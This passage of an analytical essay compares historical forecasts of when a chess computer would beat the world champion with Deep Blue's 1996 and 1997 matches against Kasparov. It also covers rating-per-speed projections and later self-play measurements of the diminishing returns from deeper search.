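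John McCarthy, who had lost his ten-year bet with Levy, made another ten-year forecast in *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, a draft dated June 1989. He thought it plausible that by 1999 known techniques and expected advances in hardware would produce a program able to beat the champion "under normal match conditions" (McCarthy, 1989). The program would probably use special chess hardware. In 1968 he had counted on an intelligent program, but this forecast required no new ideas. He still expected new ideas, because people search the tree of moves so much more efficiently than programs that he saw room for improvement by factors of thousands or even millions.

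In their foreword to the Edmonton book, Marsland and Schaeffer wrote that it might take "a few years to defeat Kasparov", but that people would inevitably have to concede. Both sounded more cautious at a conference panel in Sydney the following year. In the panel's written statements (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991, *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence*), Marsland expected the champion to lose an informal game to a computer within ten years and a 12-game match within twenty-five, or by 2016. Schaeffer believed that conventional methods would be inadequate to win a match "for a long time to come".

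Marsland based his dates on the falling cost, rising speed and growing memory of ordinary computers. IBM was building a special machine with a thousand chips, so a forecaster who thought the project would succeed had reason to expect a much earlier date. One kind of forecast was about ordinary computers and the other was about IBM's machine, but people quoted them side by side as if they estimated the same thing.

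### One game or a whole match

The Edmonton question did not specify whether a program had to win a match or only a game. When Whitley put the same question to the Usenet group in 1993, several readers answered separately for each. Don Wedding expected a machine to win a game in 1996 and a match in 2020, and Roy Eassa gave 1993 and 2003. Paul Rubin said 1996 for a game but "never" for a match. He reasoned that a champion who had lost a game to machines that kept improving would have no reason to agree to a match.

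Hyatt, who had answered the original survey, replied that he had taken its question to be about a title match. He thought any of the best programs should win at least one game in 20 against Kasparov, since the champion was no more than 200 to 300 rating points ahead.

The rough model of a game as two independent half-points gives some support to this. A machine 200 points behind has about a 6% chance of winning any one game and a 70% chance of winning at least one in 20. If it is 300 points behind, its chance of winning at least one in 20 drops to 37%. Even at 200 points behind, its chance of winning a 20-game match is less than one in a thousand. Two specialists who agreed on how strong the machines were could therefore give dates many years apart if one was thinking of a single game and the other of a match.

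Steven Edwards, a programmer in the same thread, bet $50 in 1985 that a program would reach 2400 on the American scale by the end of 1990, and he won when Hitech did so. He then bet double or nothing that a program would reach champion level by the end of 1995, either by its rating or by beating the champion in a match.

### Plans that lie beyond the search

Michael Rocks, the New Zealand columnist, stated a common objection to the rating line. He argued that a faster machine sees more tactics, short sequences of forcing moves that win material or give mate, but that tactics decide fewer games between stronger players, so better tactics "will only take a player so far". On this account, Larsen lost because he grew impatient and tried to outcalculate the machine. If Rocks was right, each doubling of speed should add fewer rating points against stronger opponents, and a projection to Kasparov's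 level based on gains against masters would be too high.

The chess historian Edward Winter gave an example in a 1989 note, reprinted in his *Chess and Computers*. In 1936 Alexander Alekhine resigned a game to José Raúl Capablanca, who then published the plan he would have followed to win. Black could have done little except wait while Capablanca moved a bishop to one long diagonal, advanced a pawn on the edge of the board, used his other bishop to tie down the enemy rooks, brought up his king, and then took his knight to the centre in three moves. The check that won material would have come only after all this.

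The plan takes at least eight moves by White, or 15 plies with Black's replies in between. The machine IBM was planning would search 14 or 15 plies in most positions, so the first gain of material would come at or just past the end of its full-width search. Capablanca could find the plan without searching the whole tree because he knew where each piece belonged and saw that Black could not interfere.

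Winter left open whether machines would succeed. He thought the outcome depended on whether programmers could teach them to judge long-term plans or, failing that, whether machines would calculate so well that this weakness hardly mattered. The two camps disagreed over much the same question. A machine that cannot find Capablanca's plan may still win if it prevents its opponent from reaching such a position, or if the opponent makes one tactical mistake on the way there.

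Schaeffer put the sceptical view more strongly in his statement for the panel, writing that it was still very easy to set up a position in which a computer had no idea what was going on, even if its speed increased 1,000-fold. At a branching factor of six, that increase adds just under four plies, which makes no difference when the point of a position lies ten or twenty plies beyond the computer's search depth.

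This is surely true of some positions. But a forecast also depends on how often they come up in real games and whether a champion can steer towards them, and Schaeffer's argument from constructed positions does not establish either. A rating averages over all the positions a player meets, so a machine could remain hopeless in a few kinds of position and still gain 200 points from searching four plies deeper in the rest.

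### Hyatt and the passed pawn

Hyatt had better evidence, because his examples came from games his own program had played. In 1989 he had forecast the year 2000. By March 1993 he suspected a date between 2010 and 2020, and he attributed the change to a problem he had been puzzling over for a couple of years.

A passed pawn is one that no enemy pawn can block or capture on its way to becoming a queen. If it is also isolated, it has no neighbouring pawn to defend it, so pieces must defend it instead. A player has to judge whether such a pawn could win the game or be lost by weighing the effort needed to attack it against the effort needed to defend it. Hyatt could usually tell by looking, but his program could not search deep enough to create the pawn, move all the pieces on both sides to their best squares, and see the result.

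Two weeks before he wrote, his program had a solid position as Black in the last round of the ACM tournament. It created an isolated passed pawn at the first opportunity and rated its position highly. It then tied up its pieces defending the pawn and was lucky to draw. In similar games, it had created such a pawn and won with it.

A simple bonus for passed pawns does not distinguish between these cases. Hyatt described another program with a large bonus for placing a rook on the seventh rank, where it normally attacks the enemy's pawns. In one game there were no pawns on that rank and the rook was needed elsewhere, but the program left it there until it was too late.

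Hyatt agreed that speed would make a great difference. If Deep Blue reached 14 plies, which he doubted, its tactics would be "nearly overwhelming". He thought computers were already beating people through tactics despite having many weaknesses in their positions, because their opponents overreached by trying to attack every weakness at once. But he had not seen Kasparov fall for such tactics and did not expect to. If tactics were not enough, he thought general rules like those he described would get a program past masters and perhaps International Masters, but not past Kasparov or Karpov.

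His new date therefore depended on chess knowledge, and he wrote that existing search depth would be enough once the knowledge was good enough. He described no evidence that ratings had stopped rising. He moved his predicted date ten to twenty years later after finding a problem he could not solve. Programmers are well placed to notice such problems, but they may give too much weight to the ones in their own programs, especially if a rival can win without solving them.

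### Could the champion adapt?

Kasparov expected to stay ahead of the machines, but he narrowed his prediction as they improved. At a press conference in Paris in January 1988, he answered "No way" when asked whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, and he offered to advise any grandmaster who was having trouble with computers. Ten months later Larsen, a grandmaster, lost to Deep Thought. In a 1989 interview with a French magazine, translated by Winter, Kasparov spoke only for himself when he said, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" He argued that no program would surpass human intelligence, which he said included intuition and imagination, and asked whether anyone could picture a machine writing a novel.

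Bob Meadley, a reader of Winter's column, was not persuaded. He pointed out that people had often called Capablanca's play machine-like and that some champions had been dull, so a program might succeed with sound technique and strategy but no originality. This is a good objection, because Kasparov had shown at most that a machine could not play as he did.

Kasparov's stronger argument was that he could prepare for strong computers. Chess for All Ages (2015), a chess blog, quotes a post about his visit to Harvard in autumn 1989, when an IBM representative announced the plan for a machine a thousand times faster. Kasparov replied that once computers were strong enough to worry him, he would take the time to find a way to deal with them. When the Deep Thought team asked his opinion the following year, he accepted that such a machine might beat grandmasters in general, "But not Karpov and me!"

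Rating projections don't account for this kind of adaptation, which had helped Levy for years. But a champion can prepare only for the machine whose games he has seen, and its programmers can secretly change it before the next match, as they had done before Levy's last one.

### What the believers in speed replied

Hsu made the simplest case for speed at a workshop during the 1988 North American computer championship. According to Marsland's *Workshop report on "New Technologies for Chess"* (1988), Belle had won the Fredkin prize for a master's rating while searching 160,000 positions per second, and Deep Thought had performed at a 2500 rating while searching 700,000. Hsu, who was already planning the thousand-chip machine, asked how much more it could possibly take to beat the world champion.

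Hsu's two examples imply a large gain from speed. Going from 160,000 to 700,000 positions per second is 2.1 doublings, and Deep Thought's result was about 300 points above Belle's, or about 140 points per doubling. At that rate, a machine would reach 2850 at only 4 million positions per second, not much more than the 3 million planned for a single chip. The gain per doubling is well above Belle's in self-play, and Deep Thought's better search probably explains much of the difference. Hsu counted selective extensions as a further advantage and said they had helped Deep Thought find a mate in 19 moves.

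Schaeffer spoke at the same workshop about how grandmasters form long-range plans. In the closing discussion, participants argued most heatedly about when, and whether, computers would compare with the best human players. They reached no real consensus, although Marsland wrote that "a sense of inevitability remained".

On chess knowledge, Hsu replied that human experts could be part of the problem. In the Sydney panel's statements, he reported that capable players had revised Deep Thought's evaluation function several times without much improvement, and had occasionally made it worse. He thought they had introduced their own prejudices. He proposed specifying only that isolated pawns mattered and having the program calculate their value from a large collection of master games, rather than asking an expert for it.

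The team had already tried this. Deep Thought's evaluation function had about 120 adjustable numbers, which the programmers set using 900 master games. One method was to change a single number at a time, have the program search every position in the collection, and keep the change if the program's moves matched the masters' more often. That would have taken years for all 120, so the team reserved it for a few difficult cases. A faster method, which took a few days, was to assume that the position a grandmaster chose was usually better than the alternatives, and calculate the whole set of numbers that best fitted this assumption.

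Hsu and colleagues judged the result about as good as the hand-tuned functions in Hitech and Cray Blitz, but probably still behind the best commercial programs. This partly answered the sceptics by showing that a program could learn a feature's value without an expert's judgment. It did not help with features that nobody had thought to include. A single average value for a passed pawn would not have solved Hyatt's problem either, because somebody still had to describe when the pawn was strong.

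### Expectations in the spring of 1997

Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in their first match, in February 1996, which strengthened the sceptics' position. He had predicted that score, according to The Forward's *20 Years Ago, Deep Blue Beat Garry Kasparov* (2017). Schaeffer and Plaat recalled in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997) that people generally believed he had grown stronger during the match and would have increased his lead in a longer one. Most experts therefore expected him to score at least four points out of six in the rematch.

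Kasparov was also in excellent form. He had just scored 8½ out of 11 against an elite field at Linares, in Spain, beating everyone who finished from second to sixth, and his rating had reached a new high of 2820. Much less was known about Deep Blue. IBM said that the new machine was twice as fast as the previous one, at about 200 million positions per second. The team had redesigned its chess chip, and grandmaster Joel Benjamin had been working full-time on its chess knowledge since August 1996.

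A predicted 4–2 win for Kasparov implies a lead of 120 rating points, which would put Deep Blue at about 2700 on the international scale. In the rough model, a machine that far behind still wins a six-game match about one time in fifteen, so an expert who predicted this score expected Kasparov to win comfortably but did not rule out a loss.

Kasparov's advantage was smaller under the usual rules for the value of speed. If his true lead in the first match was 120 rating points, doubling the machine's speed, worth between 40 and 77 points, would cut it to between 43 and 80. He could then expect to score only 3.4 to 3.7 out of six, before allowing for any improvement in the machine's chess knowledge.

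A forecaster could expect Kasparov to score four or more points in the rematch only by judging him on the last five games of the first match. He had lost the opening game and then scored four points from the other five, which corresponds to a lead of 241 rating points. Subtracting the same allowance for speed gives an expected score of between 4.3 and 4.6 points in the rematch. The experts' prediction was consistent with that calculation, but it rested on five games and on the assumption that what Kasparov had learned about the old machine would work against the new one.

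Kasparov later wrote that he had prepared for Deep Blue by following the "conventional wisdom" for playing computers: avoid early confrontations, play slowly and wait for positional mistakes. Schaeffer and Plaat, who quote his magazine article, thought he had refused to believe that Deep Blue could play much better than commercial programs.

Most computer scientists also favoured Kasparov. In the University of Alberta's staff newspaper, Lake (1997) admitted to having predicted a 4–2 win for Kasparov, and Schaeffer and Plaat wrote that most of the computer chess community did not yet expect Deep Blue to win. On 10 May, with the match level and one game left, Joseph Traub, a computer scientist at Columbia University, recalled in an email that people had once looked at the rate of improvement and predicted a machine champion by the late 1990s.

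## The 1996 and 1997 matches as a test of the forecasts

Deep Blue won the sixth game on 11 May 1997, the day after Traub's email, and took the match 3.5–2.5. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of the machine 4–2 in February 1996. The full machine played no other games under tournament conditions, so these twelve games against one opponent are the only direct test of the projections.

### The machine that IBM built

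The first match took place in Philadelphia and the second in New York. The technical figures in the table come from Campbell and colleagues, and the prize funds come from Schaeffer and Plaat.

| | February 1996 | May 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Score, Deep Blue first | 2–4 | 3.5–2.5 |
| Deep Blue's wins, draws and losses | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Prize fund | $500,000 | $1.1 million |
| Chess chips | 216 | 480 |
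| Speed of one chip, positions per second | 1.6–2 million | 2–2.5 million |
| Speed of the whole machine | 50–100 million | 126 million on average |
| Features in the evaluation function | About 6,400 | Over 8,000 |

IBM had announced that Deep Blue would search 200 million positions per second in the second match. It came close to that in quiet positions, but averaged about 100 million in positions with long sequences of forcing moves. Over all searches in the match that lasted more than a minute, it averaged 126 million. IBM's statement that the speed had doubled is also doubtful, because Chabris, in *The Last Human Champion?*, put the 1996 machine at about 100 million by the start of the first match, which would mean that the speed rose by only about a quarter.

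Neither version came near the billion positions per second that IBM had planned. In 1990 Hsu and colleagues had counted on 1,000 chips working together at an efficiency of at least 30%. IBM used 480 chips, each running at about three-quarters of the planned speed. Without any waiting or wasted work, these chips would have examined about 1.1 billion positions per second, so the machine's efficiency was about 12%. The lower efficiency reduced the speed by a factor of 2.6, the missing chips by 2.1, and the slower chips by 1.3.

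Deep Blue's full-width search in 1997 averaged 12.2 plies, after it gave up about two plies to allow for selective extensions. That matches Ken Thompson's early guess of 12 or 13 plies for a program at the champion's level. No other projection came as close, but Thompson was partly lucky, because he based his guess on Belle, which had a much simpler evaluation function.

### The projections at the real speed

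Deep Blue's average speed in 1997 was 168 times Deep Thought's 750,000 positions per second. That is 7.4 doublings, or 2.9 plies at a branching factor of six. The team had planned for 10.4 doublings. The projections of the early 1990s can be rerun from the same starting rating of 2600:

at 200 points per ply: 2600 + 2.86 × 200 ≈ 3170

at 60 points per doubling: 2600 + 7.39 × 60 ≈ 3045

at 40 points per doubling: 2600 + 7.39 × 40 ≈ 2900

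These ratings are on the American scale, where Kasparov's FIDE rating of 2820 was equivalent to about 2890 to 2920, so 2900 is a fair figure for him. The last column of the next table roughly models a game as two independent half-points.

| Assumed gain per doubling | Deep Blue's projected rating | Expected score out of six | Chance of scoring 3.5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 points (200 per ply) | 3170 | 5.0 | 4% |
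| 60 points | 3045 | 4.2 | 28% |
| 40 points | 2900 | 3.0 | 81% |

A score of 3.5 out of six implies a lead of 58 points, which puts Deep Blue at about 2958. If its 358-point gain over Deep Thought came entirely from speed, each doubling of speed added about 48 points. Deep Thought's rating was uncertain, and using 2550 or 2650 instead of 2600 changes the gain per doubling to 55 or 42 points.

Six games give only a very rough estimate of the rating gain per doubling. Deep Blue's results had a standard deviation of 0.376 points per game, so the standard error of its average score was 0.154, and the 95% range for its expected score runs from 28% to 88%. That range corresponds to a rating between 160 points below Kasparov's and 350 above it, or 2740 to 3250, and to a gain of 19 to 88 points per doubling. Even a gain of 200 points per ply, which implies a rating of 3170, is within the range,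 although a machine that strong would have needed bad luck to score only 3.5 points.

The 1996 match is stronger evidence against a gain of 200 points per ply. At 50 million positions per second, the bottom of the range for that year, the machine was 6.1 doublings faster than Deep Thought. With a gain of 77 points per doubling, it would have played at about 3070 and scored 4.3 out of six on average, but it scored two. The rough model gives about a one in 180 chance of a result that bad, and a higher speed would lower that chance. With 60 points per doubling, the chance of scoring two or less is 7%, and with 40 it is 39%.

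The 1996 match may be an unfair test of the forecasts because the machine was barely finished. According to Chabris, the team first had the use of the whole computer about two weeks before the match, and the program still tended to fail about once every four hours. The team had time for one practice run of a complete game. Nobody knew how strong the machine would be, and experts' predictions ranged from a 4–2 win for Deep Blue to a 6–0 win for Kasparov. Faults in the new software may have lowered its rating below that of a better-tested machine of the same speed. But new machines usually have faults, and a projection from speed alone makes no allowance for them.

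### What changed between the matches

If speed also accounts for the whole rating gain up to 1996, each doubling had added only 25 to 30 points by then, compared with 48 by 1997. Deep Blue's results improved by 178 rating points between the two matches, from 120 below Kasparov to 58 above. Its speed rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5. At 77 points per doubling, that is worth 26 to 103 points, so at least 75 points of the improvement must have come from something else.

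Some of the 178-point difference between the two six-game matches may have been luck. Each match result has a standard error of more than 100 rating points, so a difference that large would not be surprising even if the machine had not improved. But the people who watched the games thought it had. Simon and Munakata, in their part of the article by Seirawan and colleagues, wrote that all the grandmasters present commented on a change in the quality of its play. Schaeffer and Plaat saw fewer and less serious errors than in 1996.

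Campbell and colleagues write that after the first match they judged the machine's searching ability acceptable and decided to work on its chess knowledge. They spent the vast majority of the next year designing, testing and tuning a new evaluation function. Some of its new features addressed specific problems from the 1996 games, and others addressed weaknesses that Joel Benjamin had found in test games. The team also wrote software tools for adjusting the features' weights. Schaeffer and Plaat add that Gerald Tesauro, an IBM researcher known for a backgammon program, used neural networks to help with the tuning, and that the Spanish grandmaster Miguel Illescas was among the testers.

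A move in the second game of the rematch shows how search and knowledge worked together. For a while, Deep Blue's search favored a queen move that won material. Deeper search then lowered that move's score because Kasparov would get active play in return. After about 15 minutes, five times its normal allowance, the machine chose a quiet bishop move that kept the material gains without giving Kasparov active play. Schaeffer and Plaat note that all the relevant variations lay within its search depth. The machine needed that depth to reach the positions and a good evaluation function to score Kasparov's activity above the material.

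Kasparov could not believe that a computer had found this move and then overlooked a draw at the end of the same game, and he hinted that a human had intervened. Schaeffer and Plaat offered a simpler explanation, that the draw lay a few plies beyond the machine's search. The machine IBM had planned, at a billion positions per second, would have searched only a little over one ply deeper at a branching factor of six, so it might have missed the draw too.

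The figure of 48 points per doubling therefore includes the effect of more than seven years of programming. If half of the 358 points came from better chess knowledge and selective search, speed added only 24 points per doubling. No experiment measured the split, but half is plausible because Hitech had gained 263 points in five years on unchanged hardware.

### Kasparov's choices

Kasparov's preparation also affected the score. He had never seen a game by the new machine, and he avoided the openings he knew best, hoping to take it beyond its stored moves. Schaeffer and Plaat point out that both his losses came in openings that his rival Karpov liked to play as Black and that Kasparov was used to meeting as White. They thought this choice of openings was likely to cause him problems.

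In the second game, Kasparov resigned in a position that he may have been able to draw by checking the white king indefinitely. The drawing line included several moves that made no immediate threat, and Chabris, in *Brave New Chess World*, credits its discovery to a fan following the game on the Internet. Later writers have been less certain that the position was drawn, and Chessprogramming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* calls it "possibly drawn". Kasparov wrote afterwards that the game left a scar in his memory and kept him from concentrating fully for the rest of the match.

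Kasparov then had the better chances in games three, four and five of the 1997 match but drew all of them. In game four he reached an endgame that looked winning, but he was short of time, and later analysis showed that he had missed at least one win.

The sixth game lasted 19 moves. On his seventh, Kasparov moved a pawn and allowed Deep Blue to sacrifice a knight for a crushing attack. Opening books already gave the sacrifice as the correct reply. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had played two moves in the wrong order, and according to Chabris, his spokesman confirmed this at the time. Kasparov gave a different account in 2018, quoted on Chessprogramming Wiki. He said he had known about the sacrifice but expected a machine to retreat the knight, because machines did not give up a piece without a concrete gain in sight. To his horror, Deep Blue took the pawn at once, and he concluded that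 its team had stored the move in advance.

On either account, the last game is weak evidence of the value of searching 126 million positions per second. Without that game, the score is 2.5–2.5, which puts Deep Blue level with Kasparov at 2900 and lowers the gain to 41 points per doubling, almost the same as the 40 that Robinson had taken from Belle's results.

Half a point in a few games would have changed the result of the match. If Kasparov had played on in the second game and drawn, the score would have been 3–3, and with a draw in the sixth as well he would have won 3.5–2.5. But Deep Blue also missed a draw in the first game, after the queens came off the board. If all three games had been drawn, the match would have ended 3–3. These scores assume that none of the games affected the ones that followed, which is hard to believe of Kasparov after the second game.

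In the fifth game of the 1996 match, with the score level, Kasparov offered a draw on move 23. Deep Blue evaluated the position as slightly better for Kasparov, but its operators declined because they regarded the match as an experiment and wanted to see the game played out. Deep Blue then made a series of weak moves and lost, giving up the half point it would have had from a draw. In Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, Joseph Hoane called the refusal "the only human error" of the match.

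Mistakes like these are a small part of the uncertainty. Reversing a 3.5–2.5 result changes the estimated rating difference by 116 points, while the 95% range from six games is about 510 points wide. Blunders and premature resignations also belong in a rating, since every human player's rating includes them.

### Was Deep Blue the stronger player?

Schaeffer and Plaat did not think Deep Blue had yet shown that it was the best player. They thought Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to convert his opportunities. They also objected that Deep Blue had not qualified for the match by beating other leading players, as a human challenger must, because IBM had paid Kasparov to play. They suspected that Karpov's positional style might give the machine trouble.

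Their second objection is stronger. Kasparov's rating is based on hundreds of games against many opponents, while Deep Blue's strength against anyone but him is almost unknown. Deep Blue Junior, a smaller version, scored 2.5 out of six against three American grandmasters before the first match and three out of four against two others before the second. These ten games suggest that it played at the level of a strong grandmaster, but it ran more slowly than Deep Blue and used the older chip in some of them.

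Chabris was more impressed and called Deep Blue "one of the greatest chess players of all time". Soon after the match, Levy (1997) weighed the arguments on both sides in *Crystal Balls* and concluded that Deep Blue clearly belonged among the top four players in the world, with Kasparov, Karpov and Viswanathan Anand, though he did not place it first. His conclusion fits Regan's estimate of 2850 on the FIDE scale, which is 30 points above Kasparov's rating but has a wide margin of error.

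Another attempt to rate the players by their moves instead of their results shows how much the ratings depend on the method. *Performancerating of Kasparov and Deep Blue in their matches*, an online forum post by JBNielsen, used the chess program Rybka 4 to analyse all twelve games at 30 seconds a move and converted the errors it found into ratings. This rated Deep Blue higher even in the 1996 match, which it lost, at 2713 to Kasparov's 2661, and about 200 points higher in 1997. Lyudmil Tsvetkov replied in the same thread that a program is better at recognising good moves by another program than by a grandmaster. JBNielsen disagreed, but had warned readers not to take the experiment too seriously. The warning was justified, because the same method rated Kasparov at 1625, the level of a club player, for a game in which he beat Deep Thought in 1989.

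Deep Blue and Kasparov were probably about equally strong in May 1997. The match result makes it slightly more likely than not that the machine was stronger, but Kasparov's missed chances are evidence against that. Kasparov asked for a ten-game rematch, before which he could study ten of the machine's games against a neutral opponent. This would have tested the Deep Blue team's view that such study was worth 200 points to him, but IBM declined, and the machine never played again. According to the Computer History Museum's *Defeating the World Chess Champion*, the next two matches between a computer and a world champion both ended in ties.

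### How far off the dates were

The next table compares forecasts of when a computer would beat the champion, or reach the champion's level, with the year 1997. A minus sign means the forecast date was too early. Most of the forecasts appear above, but one is new. *Computer Chess*, an online history, reports that after Deep Thought beat Levy in 1989, its developers said the world title was three years away.

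| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Forecast date | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | By 1967 | −30 |
| Berliner, as a newspaper reported | 1989 | By 1992 | −5 |
| Deep Thought's developers | 1989 | 1992 | −5 |
| Hsu and colleagues | 1990 | 1992 at the earliest | −5 |
| Levy, extending a line through past ratings | 1986 | 1994 | −3 |
| Hsu | 1989 | 1994 | −3 |
| Adams | 1990 | By 1994 | −3 |
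| Kaufman | 1989 | 1995 | −2 |
| Kurzweil | 1990 | By 1998 | +1 |
| McCarthy | 1989 | By 1999 | +2 |
| Hyatt | 1989 | 2000 | +3 |
| Edmonton survey, median | 1989 | About 2000 | +3 |
| Edmonton survey, mean | 1989 | 2005 | +8 |
| Hyatt, after changing his mind | 1993 | 2010–2020 | +13 to +23 |
| Levy, answering the survey | 1989 | 2014 | +17 |
| Marsland | 1991 | By 2016 | +19 |
| Cahlander | 1989 | Never | No finite error |

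Kurzweil, McCarthy and Marsland each named a deadline, and Deep Blue's 1997 win met all three, so strictly speaking they were all right. But Marsland's deadline was nineteen years after the win, which makes it a weak forecast, so Kurzweil and McCarthy deserve more credit.

Forecasters who extended a rating line or based their forecasts on a planned machine were off by at most five years. Errors of more than ten years came mainly from specialists who knew ratings were rising but expected something, usually a lack of chess knowledge, to stop the rise. The clearest example is Hyatt, whose 1989 forecast was off by three years. Four more years of work on his own program led him to a much less accurate date.

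Levy made forecasts by both extrapolation and judgment. The date he extrapolated in 1986 was three years too early, and the date he chose by judgment in 1989 was 17 years too late. In *Crystal Balls*, he reviewed two decades of predictions to see who had been right, or almost right, and by what margin. He then compared these educated guesses with two extrapolations, one based on positions examined per second and the other on the yearly improvement in playing strength. He used the comparison partly to judge whether the result in New York meant that Deep Blue was stronger than Kasparov.

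Measuring errors in years favours later forecasts. *A Prediction Ahead of its Time* notes that Simon, by his own reckoning, was off by a factor of four in the length of the wait. By the same measure, Hsu and colleagues did nearly as badly in October 1990, when they thought two years might be enough and it took six and a half. Levy's line of 1986 was better than either, forecasting eight years when it took eleven. Hyatt's revised dates of 1993 were 17 to 27 years away, but the event came in four.

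The table also depends heavily on the result of one close match. If Kasparov had played slightly better, the event would have come later, and the two tied matches that followed suggest that it could have taken several more years. If a computer had first won in 2000, Hyatt's original answer and the survey's median would have been exactly right, and Levy's line would have been six years early. Seirawan, who had expected Kasparov to win easily and thought him poorly prepared, wrote that the defeat was inevitable "whether the date was 1997 or 2007".

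In the Usenet thread by Phelps and Whitley, Don Wedding and Paul Rubin had correctly named 1996 as the year a machine would win a game against the champion, which Deep Blue did on 10 February. Their match forecasts were much less accurate. Wedding expected a machine to win a match in 2020, and Rubin thought no champion would agree to play one. Another reader, Abhay Thorat, replied that a champion would play for money, "lots & lots of it". Kasparov returned in 1997 for a prize fund more than twice as large as the first, though Thorat had not expected a machine to win until 2008.

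### Late hardware, steep slopes and lucky errors

The forecast dates and rating levels were wrong for different reasons. The Deep Thought team's date of 1992 assumed the new machine would be ready by then, but its first version did not play Kasparov until 1996. That delay alone accounts for most of the error in the date. Chabris thought the schedule had been too ambitious for a team of three.

A rough calculation supports this. At the 48 points per doubling implied by the 1997 match, a machine searching a billion positions per second would have played at about 3100, or 200 points above Kasparov. If IBM had finished such a machine in 1992, it would probably have won. If speed accounted for only half the gain, or 24 points per doubling, the same machine would have reached 2850 and would have needed some of the other improvements on the team's list to beat him.

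The projected rating of 3400 was about 440 points above the level that Deep Blue's match score implies. The machine was three doublings slower than planned, which accounts for 230 of those points at the team's own rate of rating gain per doubling. The remaining 210 come from assuming too large a gain per doubling, or from bad luck in six games.

Robinson's projection of about 3000 was much closer, only about 40 points too high. But it assumed a machine that would search 3.75 billion positions per second by 1995, and Deep Blue was thirty times slower two years later. Robinson had started with Deep Thought, rated 2500 at 500,000 positions per second. From there, at 40 points per doubling of speed, Deep Blue's actual speed gives a rating of about 2820, which is 140 points too low. His projection was close because he greatly overestimated speed and underestimated the effect of other improvements,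 and the two errors nearly cancelled.

In 1995 the Deep Blue team estimated that a machine would need to search at least 150 million positions per second to match a well-prepared Kasparov. The estimate was close, since Deep Blue averaged 126 million when it narrowly won in 1997, but here too errors offset each other. The team assumed a gain of 200 rating points per ply, which was probably too high, and allowed an extra 200 points for Kasparov's study of the machine's games, though he had no such games to study in 1997. Without that allowance, the machine would need one ply less, which cuts the required speed by a factor of six to 25 million positions per second. Kasparov comfortably beat a machine at least twice that fast in 1996.

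Levy's 1986 trend line was three years early for another reason. He fitted it to programs' best performances, which can introduce a bias of about 150 points, enough to explain the whole error. Kasparov's rising rating should have made the error larger, but IBM's decision to pay for a special machine had the opposite effect.

That decision mattered for every forecast based on the calendar. At 45 points a year from Deep Thought's 2552 in 1990, a machine would have reached about 2755 by early 1995. Deep Thought 2 was close to 2600 on the FIDE scale, equivalent to 2670 to 2700 on the American one, which put it 55 to 85 points behind this projection. Two years later, Deep Blue was about 100 points ahead of it. According to Chabris, the project was nearly cancelled more than once. Without the project, the forecasts for the mid-1990s would probably have been wrong by several more years, even if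 the gain per ply had been the same.

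## Measurements after 1997 of what extra computing power adds

Forecasters before 1997 assumed that doubling a machine's speed added between 40 and 100 rating points, and most treated the gain as constant. The self-play matches of the time were too short to test this. By 2000 ordinary PCs could play thousands of games at depths of up to 12 plies. These longer matches showed that the gain from each further doubling shrinks for any one program, but the ratings of successive machines kept rising in nearly a straight line for another two decades.

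### Fritz 6 against itself

Heinz chose Fritz 6 because it was one of the strongest programs available, and anyone could buy it and repeat his experiment. In each of seven matches, one copy searched a ply deeper than the other. The program picked openings at random from its library and played each one twice, with colours reversed. To check the library for bias, Heinz also ran 2,500 games between identical eight-ply copies, and White scored 51.4%.

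| Depths in plies | Games | Deeper copy's wins | Draws | Losses | Gain in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 3,000 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 3,000 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 3,000 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 2,500 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 1,050 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 1,050 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 |
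| 12 against 11 | 1,050 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 |

The rating gain from an extra ply fell by half, from 169 points for the seventh ply to 84 for the twelfth. Heinz found with 95% confidence that an extra ply was worth less at nine to twelve plies than at six to eight, but he could not measure the rate of decline precisely. The data were also consistent with a constant gain at the shallower depths and a lower constant gain at the deeper ones, though he thought this highly unlikely.

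Even Fritz's largest gain was below the average gain in every earlier experiment that varied search depth. One likely reason is that Fritz, like other later programs, searched unpromising moves less deeply, so an extra ply took less computation. A gain of 84 points per ply would be 33 points per doubling of computing power at a branching factor of six, but 53 at a factor of three.

ProDeo, an older style of program, gave similar results. rebel13.nl's *Experiments*, a collection of tests on a computer chess site, reports that it gained 209 points from its sixth ply and 91 from its twelfth. The next four plies added between 76 and 102 points each, with no clear further decline, though the last matches had only 200 games.

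In 1997 Junghanns and colleagues argued that frequent mistakes made diminishing returns in self-play hard to see. The Fritz results fit their explanation, since Fritz was a much better program than the ones they had tested. Its games were also shorter, averaging 63 to 68 moves, so small advantages had less time to add up.

### How draws reduce the gain

The copy of Fritz that searched deeper lost about 11% of its games at most depths, but its share of wins fell from 56% to 36% as draws became more common. More draws move the score closer to 50% and the rating difference closer to zero.

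By a rough calculation, the increase in draws accounts for 42 of the 75 points by which the gain fell between the shallowest match and the deepest. The deeper copy won 4.2 games for each one it lost in the shallowest match, and three for each loss in the deepest. If the deepest match had kept that three-to-one ratio but had no more draws than the shallowest, the gain would have been 126 points instead of 84.

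The effect is much larger in today's best programs. In October 2021, rebel13.nl's *time odds matches* compared two copies of each of 11 programs by playing them against each other, one with one second per move and the other with two. The copy of Fruit 2.1 with two seconds won 48% of its games, lost 13% and gained 121 rating points. Fruit was rated about 2700. Stockfish 14, rated about 3700, won only 13% with two seconds, lost less than 3% and gained 38 points. Stockfish had the better ratio of wins to losses, but it drew 84% of its games.

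Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped develop the program Komodo, made the same point while those matches were under way. In a post quoted in *Stockfish and Dragon time odds matches* (Blass, 2021), he wrote that so many draws would keep the rating gains small even if the ratio of wins to losses was huge.

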